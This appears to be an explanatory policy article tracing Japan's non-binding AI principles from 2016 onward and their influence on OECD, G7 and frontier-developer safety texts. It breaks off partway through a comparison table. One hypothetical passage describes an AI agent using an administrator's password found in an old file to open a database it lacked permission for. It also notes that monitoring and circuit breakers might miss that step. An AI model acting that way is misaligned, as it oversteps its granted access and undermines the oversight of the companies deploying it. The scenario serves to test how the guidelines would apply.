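# Japan's non-binding AI principles and their influence on frontier AI safety commitments

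## What non-binding AI rules are and why Japan chose them

Since 2016 Japan has governed artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through principles and guidelines that carry no penalties. Japanese ministers and officials have promoted the same approach abroad, in the G7 group of large advanced economies and in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy countries. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, Yoshinaga (2025) credits Japan with helping to shape the AI principles of the G7, the OECD and the G20. A larger claim is that Japan also influenced the companies that build the most capable AI models. That claim holds only if Japanese ideas influenced the international texts, those texts influenced the companies' safety commitments, and the commitments influenced what the companies did.

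Japan's domestic approach is changing. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to the country's AI law, the Jiji Press news agency reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

### Soft law and its relatives

Lawyers call rules of this kind soft law. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as instruments that set substantive expectations which government cannot directly enforce. That definition includes private standards and companies' own principles. A narrower usage, covering only what public bodies issue or endorse, suits the Japanese case better because it separates government guidelines from company promises, and either can exist without the other.

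The AI Strategic Council, an expert body that advises the Japanese government, surveyed several kinds of instrument in its December 2024 draft, *Interim Report (Tentative)*. The instruments differ in how precise they are and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Form | What it is | Example | If a company ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | A broad aim, with no method attached | Japan's 2016 principle that people should remain able to control AI systems | No formal consequence |
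| Guideline | Advice on putting principles into practice | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business (2024) | No formal consequence |
| Code of conduct | A list of actions expected of a defined group | The G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developers of advanced AI (2023) | No formal consequence |
| Company commitment | A promise about the company's own conduct | US developers' pledges from July 2023 on sharing risk information and investing in cybersecurity | Criticism, and sometimes a claim of deception |
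| Framework law | A statute that sets aims and creates institutions | Japan's AI Promotion Act (2025) | The state may investigate and advise |
| Binding duty | A legal obligation backed by sanctions | The EU AI Act's duty to evaluate the largest general-purpose models | An order or a fine |

The AI Promotion Act, Japan's framework law, is the hardest of these to classify. Parliament passed it like any other statute, but *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* (Inoue and Kamata, 2025) calls it a soft-law instrument because it creates no enforceable rights or duties. The AI Strategic Council thought a statute that spells out responsibilities could still discipline companies to some degree, even without restrictions.

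Company commitments can be more binding than they appear. Marchant points out that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then fails to. This argument does not apply to companies that made no such promise.

### How a rule without penalties could change conduct

Developers may come to share an idea of what a competent company does. In Japan, Yoshinaga writes, ministries often invite leading organisations onto the commissions that draft guidelines, and members become implicitly committed to the result. This works only if the companies that matter take part and the text is precise enough that people can tell who is following it. Marchant finds soft law weak on both counts, because the "good guys" comply while the "bad guys" stay away, and the wording is often too vague for anyone to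 measure compliance.

Concern for reputation can influence companies that do not share an expectation but dislike being seen to fall short of it. Yoshinaga's informed judgement, which is not a measured result, is that Japanese companies fear reputational harm far more than legal penalties. The government can add some pressure by publishing the name of a business that breaches its obligations under the AI Promotion Act, according to Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan*. But for reputational pressure to work well, outsiders need comparable information about all companies. *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka's paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned of a scheme in which companies that cooperate are criticised for what they disclose while companies that refuse face no scrutiny. Under such a scheme, companies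 would have a reputational incentive not to disclose.

A public buyer can turn a guideline into a contract term. In May 2025, Japan's Digital Agency issued a procurement guideline that, according to Yoshinaga, applies the common principles of the AI Guidelines for Business throughout government purchasing. Marchant notes that insurers, research funders and business partners can set similar conditions. Such conditions work only if someone checks compliance and the supplier wants the contract enough to change its practice. A Japanese ministry's order probably matters much more to a domestic software firm than to a company that sells one model worldwide.

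Non-binding rules can also have an effect through the courts, by influencing the standard of care, which is the caution a court expects of a reasonable person or company in the defendant's position. Marchant argues that a company's failure to follow a well-known voluntary standard could serve as evidence of carelessness in a product liability or personal injury case. Marchant was writing about the United States. Inoue and Kamata think Japan's guidelines may influence Japanese courts too, though they cite no judgment. Such a case requires an injured person who can prove what caused the injury, and a standard specific enough to compare with what the company did. It also arises only after the harm has occurred. The prospect of paying damages may make a developer more careful, but that incentive weakens where the possible harm exceeds what the developer could pay.

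Finally, companies may follow a voluntary rule to head off a compulsory one, or to prepare for it. Voluntary rules do sometimes become binding. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. But the threat of regulation has to be credible, and in Japan it has not always been. Habuka recounts that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in February 2024, and the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team that May, both recommended regulating large foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products run). By February 2025 the government had dropped the idea, which Habuka attributes partly to the difficulty of assessing the safety of advanced models, President Trump's repeal of the previous US executive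 order on AI, and an election that left the ruling party without a majority. A developer following Japanese policy in 2025 had little reason to expect a statute with penalties, but by late November 2026 there was an outline of one.

### Frontier AI and the risks that grow with capability

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change from year to year. Legislators need a fixed line, and some use a compute threshold, which measures the calculations used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU presumes "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP, while California and other US states apply the term "frontier model" from 10^26, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a 日本時事新聞 news report on the working group reviewing Japan's AI law. At the group's first meeting, in October 2026, a participant objected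 that the compute involved would fall over time and that the law would also need a measure of capability. Two years earlier, the AI Strategic Council had similarly noted that some high-performing models no longer depended on scale.

The council describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can carry out various tasks at the level of humans. AGI-relevant risks are large-scale harms that grow with general capability, chiefly loss of human control over AI systems, AI-enabled cyberattacks and help with mass-casualty weapons. The last two are a concern even if AGI is not near. The working group's outline of 18 November 2026 contains nearly the same list. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), it covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, and unexpected behaviour by AI, where any of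 these causes serious disruption to society.

Japanese debate has often divided AI risks differently. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 paper on Japan's strategy, separates "real social risks", such as unsafe products and rights violations, from AGI risks, by which it means fears for humanity's survival. The paper attributes Japan's preference for soft law mainly to a lack of Western-style anxiety about AGI risks. Cyberattacks and weapons are hard to place in this division because they are real social risks that also get worse as general capability rises.

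### The Japanese bodies involved

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) drafted the early AI principles and the guidelines on research and use. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promotes industrial innovation, turned the principles into advice companies could apply. The Cabinet Office develops strategy for the whole government, with staff on short-term transfer, mostly from those two ministries, according to the same CSIS paper. The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), which the government set up in February 2024 within its Information-technology Promotion Agency, develops methods and standards for evaluating AI safety.

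### Japan's reasons

METI (2021) compared non-binding guidelines for companies, international standards, and binding "horizontal" regulation, meaning one law across all sectors. According to Yoshinaga's summary, METI concluded that Japan should rely primarily on soft law, at least for the time being.

Japan chose non-binding rules partly because AI develops quickly. In the AI Guidelines for Business, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI point to the time lag between making law and developing AI, and add that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. The ministries have shown that guidelines can move faster, publishing the first version in April 2024 and updating it in November 2024, March 2025 and March 2026. However, rapid progress can also be a reason for binding rules, because it brings dangerous capabilities sooner. Jiji Press gave the rapid advance of AI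 as the background to the penalties outlined in November 2026.

A second reason is Japan's tradition of administrative guidance, in which agencies steer private conduct through recommendations that have no legal force. KeAi's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, a publisher's summary of a 2026 review by Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama, says that voluntary guidelines constrain companies in practice because of this tradition, a corporate culture attentive to compliance, and close ties between ministries and organised business. The AI Strategic Council also argued that, because Japanese companies take compliance so seriously, a new regulation might make them unnecessarily hesitant about research and new services.

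Japan also already had laws covering some uses of AI. Financial law requires high-speed algorithmic traders to register and manage their risks, and the Road Traffic Act permits highly automated driving under set conditions. Habuka defends this reliance on sector laws by arguing that AI mostly amplifies existing risks. That seems right for medical devices or cars, but it is less convincing for frontier models, because sector laws govern uses. A participant in the working group's first meeting pointed out that no such law covers the stage when a developer builds and experiments with a model, and some of the most serious risks could arise at that stage.

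Another reason is that Japan lags in AI. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, the official page on the AI Promotion Act, states that AI development and use in Japan are behind. According to a summary by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the government's AI Basic Plan of December 2025 also describes limited adoption and growing delays in investment. Japan has an ageing population and labour shortages from nursing to construction, and Yokoyama sees the urgent problem as "the economic and social cost of AI going unused". This is a good reason to spare a small manufacturer from paperwork, but a weaker reason to spare a handful of frontier developers from safety duties, unless those duties would delay or raise the price of the models that the manufacturer wants to use.

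The AI Strategic Council cited a survey in which 77% of respondents in Japan thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought they could use it safely under current rules. Public complacency therefore does not explain Japan's choice of non-binding rules very well, although the CSIS paper describes the Japanese as more optimistic than Western populations about AI's future effects.

### Few frontier developers are Japanese

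Most of these reasons depend on companies sitting on Japanese commissions and caring what Japanese ministries think of them. Few of the companies that build frontier models are Japanese. The AI Strategic Council acknowledged that overseas companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan, and that distance can make it hard to get their cooperation. Peer pressure in Tokyo may therefore have little effect on companies whose competitors, investors and regulators are elsewhere.

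Yoshinaga replies that foreign companies too could face operational restrictions or closer oversight if they ignored guidelines. In an early case, in June 2023, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission gave OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, a non-binding warning about transparency and safeguards. Inoue and Kamata, writing two years later, knew of no further public warning or enforcement action by the commission. The case shows that a Japanese agency can address a foreign developer directly, but not whether the warning changed anything at OpenAI.

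Evidence from the AI Promotion Act is less encouraging. The working group recorded that some companies had not cooperated with the state's inquiries under the Act. It did not name them, so the refusals cannot be attributed to foreign firms, but they weaken the claim that companies in Japan's market reliably follow guidance. Wang and Yokoyama raise a related worry, that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare, high-impact events. Although a few refusals matter little when the aim is to improve average practice, even one matters a great deal if the company has a model that can help build a weapon.

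Binding law is also hard to apply to companies outside Japan. At the working group's first meeting, participants called for any new rules to be effective against foreign companies, since otherwise the burden would fall on domestic ones. The AI Strategic Council had suggested working through a foreign company's branch or representative in Japan. Some foreign developers have such a presence, and Google and the Japanese arms of OpenAI and Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, all appeared at the working group's hearing on 11 November 2026.

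The objection mainly weakens the idea that domestic guidelines alone could have influenced frontier developers. Japan could still have influenced them indirectly through international texts, where it put much of its effort. According to the CSIS paper, Japan recognises that it cannot set de facto standards like the United States or drive global standardisation like the EU, so it has sought international agreement on core principles that different national systems can share.

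### Main texts, 2016 to 2026

Chronologies by CSIS (2025) and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cover many of the earlier texts. The date of the latest business guidelines comes from the ministry and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026).

- **April 2016:** Japan proposes AI research and development principles to G7 ministers in Takamatsu.
- **July 2017:** MIC publishes its draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions.
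- **March 2019:** The Cabinet Office publishes the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI.
- **May 2019:** The OECD Council adopts the OECD AI Principles.
- **August 2019:** MIC publishes the AI Utilization Guidelines.
- **July 2021:** METI publishes version 1.1 of *AI Governance in Japan*.
- **January 2022:** METI publishes version 1.1 of its Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles.
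- **October 2023:** The G7 issues the Hiroshima Code of Conduct.
- **April 2024:** MIC and METI merge three earlier guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business.
- **May 2024:** The OECD updates its principles, and companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- **February 2025:** The Cabinet Office releases the final interim report on AI law, and the OECD launches the Hiroshima reporting framework.
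- **May 2025:** Parliament passes the AI Promotion Act, which takes full effect on 1 September.
- **December 2025:** The government adopts guidelines under the Act and the first AI Basic Plan.
- **March 2026:** MIC and METI issue version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business.
- **July 2026:** The government adopts the second AI Basic Plan.
- **November 2026:** A government panel outlines a bill to add duties and penalties to the AI Promotion Act.

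## What Japan's principles said about controlling AI, from 2016 onward

On 29 April 2016, Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, presented eight principles for AI research and development to G7 ministers in Takamatsu. Her ministry's one-page *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* lists them, including a controllability principle that calls for "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans".

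Takaichi expected AI to become very capable. She told reporters that people thought AI would some day match human intelligence, according to the ministry's transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016). The handout had a narrower subject, "AI to be networked". MIC, the telecommunications ministry, was mainly interested in what would happen once many AI systems were connected through the internet.

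Takaichi asked the G7 to lead discussions towards a non-binding international framework, rather than to adopt the eight principles, and the other countries agreed, according to *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a presentation by a MIC official. The Japan Times likewise reported general support for "further discussion".

MIC gave the drafting to a group of outside experts, the Conference toward AI Network Society. It published the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions on 28 July 2017, the date on MIC's notice *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The draft has nine principles, each with an explanatory comment. The table compares the Takamatsu handout with Tsuchiya's English version of the 2017 principles, both slightly shortened.

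| Principle | Takamatsu, April 2016 | Draft guidelines, July 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collaboration | Absent | Pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work together |
| Transparency | Ensure the ability to explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to verifiable inputs and outputs and explainable judgments |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to the controllability of AI systems |
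| Safety | Consider danger to the lives and bodies of users and third parties | Consider harm to life, body or property "through actuators or other devices" |
| Security | Ensure robustness and dependability | Pay attention to security |
| Privacy | Consider the privacy of users and third parties | Unchanged in substance |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Unchanged in substance |
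| User assistance | Consider how the system can help users and offer them choices | Unchanged in substance |
| Accountability | Accomplish accountability to stakeholders | Make efforts to fulfil accountability |

The handout referred to "ensuring" transparency, controllability and security. By 2017 the wording was that developers should "pay attention" to all three, and the controllability principle no longer included the words "by humans". Neither text was binding, so the change had no legal effect. But it lowered the standard by which outsiders could judge a developer, because a company can pay attention to controllability and still release a system that nobody can reliably stop.

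### What the 2017 draft asked developers to do

The comments on the principles are more demanding than the principles themselves. *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (Kozuka, 2018) discusses each one. On controllability, the drafters encouraged developers to verify and validate a system before real use, checking that it meets its specification and suits its purpose. They also encouraged developers to consider human supervision and countermeasures such as shutting the system down or cutting it off from the network.

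A summary of the draft from June 2017, in the Conference toward AI Network Society's *報告書2017（案）* (2017), qualifies the supervision of AI in two ways. Other trustworthy AI systems may do the supervising instead of people, and developers need only attend to effective supervision as far as the characteristics of the chosen technology allow. The second qualification is awkward because it lowers the expectations on developers whose technology is harder to supervise. The draft could have included a request that developers consider controllability when choosing a technology. Its list of future tasks treats supervision by AI as unfinished work and includes research on AI that can monitor, warn, stop, disconnect or repair other AI systems.

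The safety comment is mostly about machines. Kozuka reports that it distinguishes intrinsic safety, such as limiting the kinetic energy of a moving part, from functional safety, such as adding automatic braking. If a system makes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies or property, the developer should explain the thinking behind its design to users and other stakeholders. This advice suits a care robot or a self-driving car but fits badly with a model that explains how to make a weapon, because the model has no moving parts and a person does the harm.

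The 2017 draft's security guidance dealt with attacks on AI systems. Under this guidance, developers should protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and ensure that systems work as intended without unauthorised outsiders controlling them. They should test this in advance and build in protection from the design stage. The guidance did not cover people using AI systems to attack others, so loss of control was the only AGI-relevant risk the draft directly addressed. It came closest to addressing weapons in the comment on ethics, which referred to international humanitarian law.

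### Which systems the draft covered

The draft defined "AI software" as software that can change its own outputs or programs during use by learning from data, information or knowledge. Preferred Networks, a Japanese machine-learning company, quoted this definition in comments to the government in May 2018 and objected that it covered almost everything. Japanese text-input software, for example, would fit the definition because it reorders its suggestions based on the user's earlier choices.

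Self-modification was therefore part of the definition of AI, and the drafters did not reserve the term for dangerous cases. On Kozuka's reading of the transparency principle, a developer is not excused if a self-learning system becomes harmful after release, and should have made it possible to find out afterwards how the system learned. The definition sets no minimum level of capability, so the same principles cover a shopping site that adapts to its customers and a system that rewrites its own code.

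The principles would have applied to a general AI too. Takaichi had raised the prospect of human-level AI a year earlier, but neither Kozuka nor the conference's summary describes any extra duty for developers of general or highly autonomous systems.

Kozuka also found that the draft does not mention enforcement and carefully avoids liability. He suggests that the drafters may have meant it as a kind of safe harbour, since a developer that followed the guidelines could at least show that it had no bad motive. A lawyer might equally see a developer that skipped the advance testing as possibly liable.

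### Objections from companies

Large technology companies took part in the drafting. The conference's members included the president of Microsoft Japan, the chief executive of Hitachi, the chairmen of NEC and Fujitsu, a Google public policy director, and academic AI researchers such as Yutaka Matsuo and Masashi Sugiyama. Executives from Google, Microsoft and IBM also sat on the subgroup that worked on the development principles.

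Other businesses were less comfortable. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE) responded to a public consultation by the conference's secretariat, which closed on 31 January 2017. It wanted a free and open environment for development and a clearer distinction between AI and existing information systems. It thought future privacy problems were better handled at the end-user stage than during development. It also warned that promoting disclosure by developers or third-party certification could discourage developers and hold back innovation.

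JANE had some reason to worry about certification and similar schemes. The secretariat's December 2016 issues paper had listed as open questions how to make the principles effective and how to use the market to do so.

The published draft gave JANE much of what it wanted on burdens. One of its five "basic philosophies" is to avoid placing an excessive burden on developers, and under the transparency comment they are not expected to disclose algorithms, source code or training data. The conference's summary leaves standards bodies and similar organisations to publish recommended models, and does not mention certification. Takaichi had proposed a non-binding framework from the start, so the draft's voluntary status was not a concession. The conference did not give way on privacy and still asked developers to assess the impact in advance.

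The definition of AI was still unsettled in 2018, when Preferred Networks raised the problem with a Cabinet Office council working on AI principles. Minutes of the council's first meeting list Hiroshi Maruyama, a Preferred Networks fellow, as a member. The company asked the council to make clear in each discussion whether it meant general AI, information systems at large, or applications of statistical machine learning. It argued that their risks and benefits differ, so applying conclusions about one to another could sacrifice benefits or hide real risks.

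Preferred Networks called general AI a hypothesis with no visible technical path, and feared that debates based on fiction would distract from realistic dangers. Its complaint about the definition was sound, since a rule that covers nearly all software cannot impose strict requirements. Its view of general AI has held up less well, as MIC and METI write in the current *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) that foundation models have driven the development of general-purpose AI since 2021.

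### Controllability loses its heading in 2019

The Cabinet Office council's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) differs from the 2017 draft on control and safety. Its seven headings are human-centric AI; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. Neither controllability nor safety is among them. Kozuka had expected the council, which had the draft among its papers, to produce a more or less similar set of rules.

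One of the council's three basic philosophies, human dignity, concerns AI's control over people. MIC and METI restate it in the current guidelines as a warning against depending too much on AI and against using AI to control people's behaviour. This is a reasonable aim for society, but it gives engineers nothing to build or test. Unintended behaviour by AI does appear under the security principle. *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, summarises that principle as covering unintended behaviour or disruption "caused by malicious interference", although AI systems can also misbehave without interference.

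The Cabinet Office probably left out control more because of its audience than because it had decided control no longer mattered. It was writing for society as a whole, including schools and government, while MIC had written for developers.

MIC next addressed the people who use AI. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) explains that developers cannot deal with some matters alone, because an AI system's outputs or programs may keep changing as it learns in use. The finished AI Utilization Guidelines followed in 2019, and METI's governance guidelines in 2021 and 2022. This shift was useful for controlling AI because the people in a position to notice a problem and stop a system often work for the company using it.

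### Controllability in the AI Guidelines for Business

When MIC and METI merged these guidelines into one document in 2024, they addressed it to developers, to providers who build AI into products and services, and to businesses that use AI. The current version, 1.2, includes controllability under its safety principle. All three groups should ensure that humans can control AI "as necessary", including through periodic and objective monitoring. How much control is necessary depends on the AI's characteristics and purpose, and on how severe and how likely rights violations would be.

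MIC and METI's text is in some ways stronger than the 2017 text. It again uses the word "ensure" and again mentions humans. In 2017 developers only had to do what the technology allowed, whereas now the amount of control is supposed to rise with the danger. MIC and METI also tell companies to keep to uses of AI that they can control and to decide in advance how they will respond if safety is threatened. Safety now includes people's minds and the environment. The ministries also say developers should use guardrails against risks such as inappropriate output or the loss of control of a linked robot.

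The main part of the guidelines also drops earlier references to shutting a system down or disconnecting it from the network. It calls for risk analysis but, unlike the 2017 comment, not for advance testing of controllability itself. The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) assigns methods to an appendix, so a manager who reads only the main part may not learn that a way to shut the system down is worth having.

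The main part addresses the most serious risks from frontier AI mostly by reproducing the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct, and it encourages developers of advanced systems to refer to that code. The guidelines the government adopted in December 2025 under the AI Promotion Act add little on control. Clifford Chance reports that they encourage companies to use the latest technology and expertise to deal with unintended behaviour and malfunctions, but set no mandatory standards.

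Version 1.2 was the first to define AI agents, describing an agent as an AI system that perceives its environment and "acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". According to ministry slides from March 2026, agents and physical AI, such as robots, were spreading and bringing new risks. The ministries' advisers therefore wanted specific risks and precautions set out for each kind of business. The new material covers actions that humans did not intend and the larger number of ways to attack an agent. 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026) reports that it suggests keeping humans involved in decisions and granting agents only the access rights they need.

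Seven months later, the officials and Japan AISI staff who act as the guidelines' secretariat judged this material too basic and poorly organised. On 30 October 2026 they showed an expert panel a list of precautions for agents, with separate tasks for developers, providers and users. They plan to publish the updated guidelines in late March 2027. The panel is still discussing the contents and wording, so the ministries have not yet settled on the list.

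In a survey of member companies of five industry associations in October and November 2025, 81% of respondents knew of the guidelines and 46% used them, up from 79% and 40% a year earlier. The respondents were probably more interested in AI than the average Japanese company, because one of the associations was the Japan Deep Learning Association. The internet company LINE Yahoo told the panel that it consults the guidelines when turning abstract policies into internal rules. This is evidence that the guidelines influence a company that applies AI in Japan, but it does not show whether they would change how a frontier developer builds a model.

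### An agent with access to company systems

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to reorganise its customer records over four days. A foreign developer trained the underlying model, a software vendor built the agent, and the manufacturer gave it a login to several databases. On the second night, the agent lacks permission to open one of them, so it uses an administrator's password it finds in an old file and carries on.

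| | 2017 draft guidelines | Current guidelines, version 1.2 | Proposal for March 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who should act | The developer, and perhaps the vendor | Developer, vendor and manufacturer | All three, with separate tasks |
| Access | No specific measure in Kozuka's account | Minimum necessary access rights | Developer limits the data the model draws on; vendor limits its tools; manufacturer checks whether it exceeds its rights |
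| Supervision | Supervision by humans or trustworthy AI, as far as the technology allows | Periodic monitoring by humans, as necessary | Vendor provides a way for the agent to request approval; manufacturer designs the approval procedure |
| Stopping | Consider shutdown or disconnection | Decide in advance how to respond to danger | Developer builds in a "circuit breaker"; vendor monitors the service; manufacturer sets the procedure for stopping |
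| Records | Make it possible to verify what happened | Keep logs as far as possible | Unified logs and incident reporting where several agents work together |

The 2017 draft would probably cover this agent, because its definition was based on software that changes its outputs through learning, and the agent takes notes and adjusts its work to what it finds. The manufacturer would have no duties, because the draft applied only to developers. The vendor's position is less clear, because the secretariat's paper of December 2016 proposed to treat anyone who combined several AI systems into one as a developer, but a business that used another developer's AI as a user. A vendor that built its agent on a single model bought from another developer could argue that it was a user.

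The security principle would hardly help, since no outsider steered the agent. The controllability principle is more relevant because it would encourage the developer to test controllability in advance and consider whether someone could shut the agent down. But it would not establish whether anyone had to be watching on the second night.

Under the current guidelines, the manufacturer should also check that the agent is working according to its specification and follow the vendor's instructions. The vendor should keep the agent within the uses the developer intended. If the three companies have restricted the agent's access properly, using the administrator's password is plainly a breach. But they have to decide for themselves how often to do "periodic" monitoring, and a weekly check would miss the whole four-day task.

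They must also decide which actions need human approval. The government is considering a clearer rule for its own staff. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under a draft from the Digital Agency, an official would confirm any irreversible operation by an agent, such as sending money. A similar rule for businesses would let the agent sort records overnight but require a person's approval before it deleted any. The rule might not have prevented the use of the password, since logging in does not look irreversible.

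The proposal for March 2027 would make it easier to see who had failed to do what. It also gives the manufacturer a good deal of work, including regular log checks, procedures for escalating problems and staff training. 日本時事新聞 doubts that small companies and local authorities could manage all this, and suggests separating minimum measures from desirable ones. The secretariat has asked the panel whether any of the measures would be too difficult.

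If the manufacturer halts the agent halfway through, the records may be left in a worse state than if it had finished. None of the three texts specifies who should make that decision or sets a standard of proof for the developer's claim that the agent will stop when told to. The circuit breaker in the 2027 proposal is meant to act when it detects abnormal behaviour, but it may detect none in this case, because the agent has logged in with a genuine password and is doing the job it was given.

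## How far Japan influenced the OECD and G20 principles

On 22 May 2019 the OECD's council adopted a recommendation on AI, usually known as the OECD AI Principles. Less than three weeks later, G20 ministers meeting in Japan endorsed AI principles drawn from it. Yoichi Iida, a senior MIC official, has spoken of Japan's role in proposing the OECD principles in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI*, but Japan's proposal that year was for a discussion among G7 countries. The OECD text grew out of the work of an expert group in which Japan had two members.

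### Four kinds of influence

Japan influenced an international text if, without Japanese efforts, the text would have come later, had different content or never existed. A government can have that effect by putting a subject on the agenda, supplying wording, people or money, or hosting the meeting where the decision is made.

If Japan helped set the agenda, the order of events should show it, and people outside Japan should trace the work back to a Japanese proposal. Japan's influence on the wording is much harder to prove. The best evidence would be successive drafts or a negotiator's account. Without those, a shared phrase or idea is some evidence if it is unusual and appeared first in a Japanese text, but very little if it is common. Both Japan and the OECD call for transparency, for example, but so do 33 of the 38 government guidelines from four regions compared in *Report 2022* (2022)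 by the Conference toward AI Network Society, which advises MIC.

Staff lists, membership lists and budgets record the people and money a country provided, although a name on a list does not show what the person contributed. Hosting is the easiest kind of involvement to establish, but it reveals the least about who shaped the content, because a chair can steer a text to adoption without having written any of it.

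### From Takamatsu to the OECD

The official record of the 2016 Takamatsu meeting describes a Japanese proposal on AI, while later Japanese accounts, including Tsuchiya's and the preface to the 2017 draft, describe an agreement. In the *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the entries on data localisation and cybersecurity begin "we agreed", but the entry on AI begins "Japan proposed". Japan proposed a study, involving international organisations, of the social and economic effects of networked AI, which would feed into a discussion of possible principles. Either way, the proposal reached someone who could act on it, because Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, attended as an observer.

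The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016. In September 2017, G7 ministers meeting in Turin adopted a vision of "human-centric" AI, and an annex to their declaration referred to "the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu". Tsuchiya quotes the passage, which also mentions MIC's work on guidelines. It is good evidence of Japan's influence, since the ministers wrote it at the time and Italy, not Japan, held the chair. In October 2017, the OECD and MIC jointly held a two-day AI conference in Paris. The G7 took up AI again under Canada in 2018, and that May the OECD's digital economy committee decided to set up an expert group.

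OECD officials have since given Japan credit. Wyckoff (2023) headed a slide "How it began: 2016 G7 in Takamatsu". Another OECD director, Sheehan, told the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT that the work had started in 2016 "with a good push from Japan". Sheehan may have been polite to a Japanese publication, but that motive is less likely for Wyckoff, who was speaking in Vienna. However, the background note that the OECD publishes with the recommendation begins the history with the OECD's own 2016 forum and does not mention Takamatsu.

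MIC states in *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024) that the OECD began to study AI in response to Japan's recommendations. Japan probably did get the OECD to start sooner, but the OECD would probably have studied AI anyway, since Canada, France and the European Commission all had their own AI initiatives by the end of 2018.

### Who drafted the principles

The expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and once in Dubai. National delegations nominated some members and the OECD's secretariat invited others, according to OECD slides. The OECD's list has 55 members, including Japan's two, Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo and Susumu Hirano of Chuo University. Kentaro Kotsuki of MIC is listed as an additional contributor.

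Other countries had at least as strong a position in the expert group. South Korea and the United States each had three members, and South Korea's included Wonki Min, who chaired both the group and the OECD committee above it. The subgroup leaders came from Mexico, Slovenia, the United States and France. OpenAI and DeepMind each had a member, so two frontier developers had a say in the principles before any government asked the companies to follow them.

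Japan also had a less visible route to influence through Nobuhisa Nishigata, an MIC official who worked at the OECD from 2017 to 2021 as an economist and policy analyst on AI. His biography in *Greetings from Hosting Government* lists scoping and developing the principles among his tasks. An official inside the secretariat can have more influence than a delegate who attends four meetings, because staff usually prepare the papers that delegates discuss. But the biography does not connect him with any particular sentence in the principles, and a secretariat official is supposed to work for all the members.

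There is little evidence about whether Japan funded the OECD's work. Wyckoff's slide about Takamatsu includes the line "Annex on AI Research Guidelines which fund OECD work", which could mean that Japan paid for some of the early work or only that the work built on the guidelines. The slide gives no sum. MIC may also have shared the cost of the 2017 conference, but Tsuchiya mentions only that the ministry took part.

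After the experts finished their paper, the OECD's digital economy committee turned it into a draft recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Government delegates could therefore add or remove wording. Forty-two countries adopted the result (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

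### The 2017 draft and the 2019 text

MIC's advisers wrote their 2017 draft as a basis for discussion at the G7 and the OECD, so comparing it with the OECD's text is a fair test of its influence. The table compares the nine Japanese principles, using the English wording in the OECD's *AI R&D Guidelines* database entry, with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as first adopted.

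| Japan's draft, 2017 | OECD recommendation, May 2019 | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collaboration: attention to whether AI systems can connect and work together | No such principle for developers; governments should promote standards for interoperable AI | Mostly absent |
| Transparency: verifiable inputs and outputs, explainable judgments | Information that lets people understand and challenge outcomes; traceable data and decisions | Close match, with a right to challenge added |
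| Controllability: attention to the controllability of AI systems | "Capacity for human determination", as one example of a safeguard | Much changed |
| Safety: no harm to life, body or property "through actuators or other devices" | No unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or adverse conditions | Same subject, much wider |
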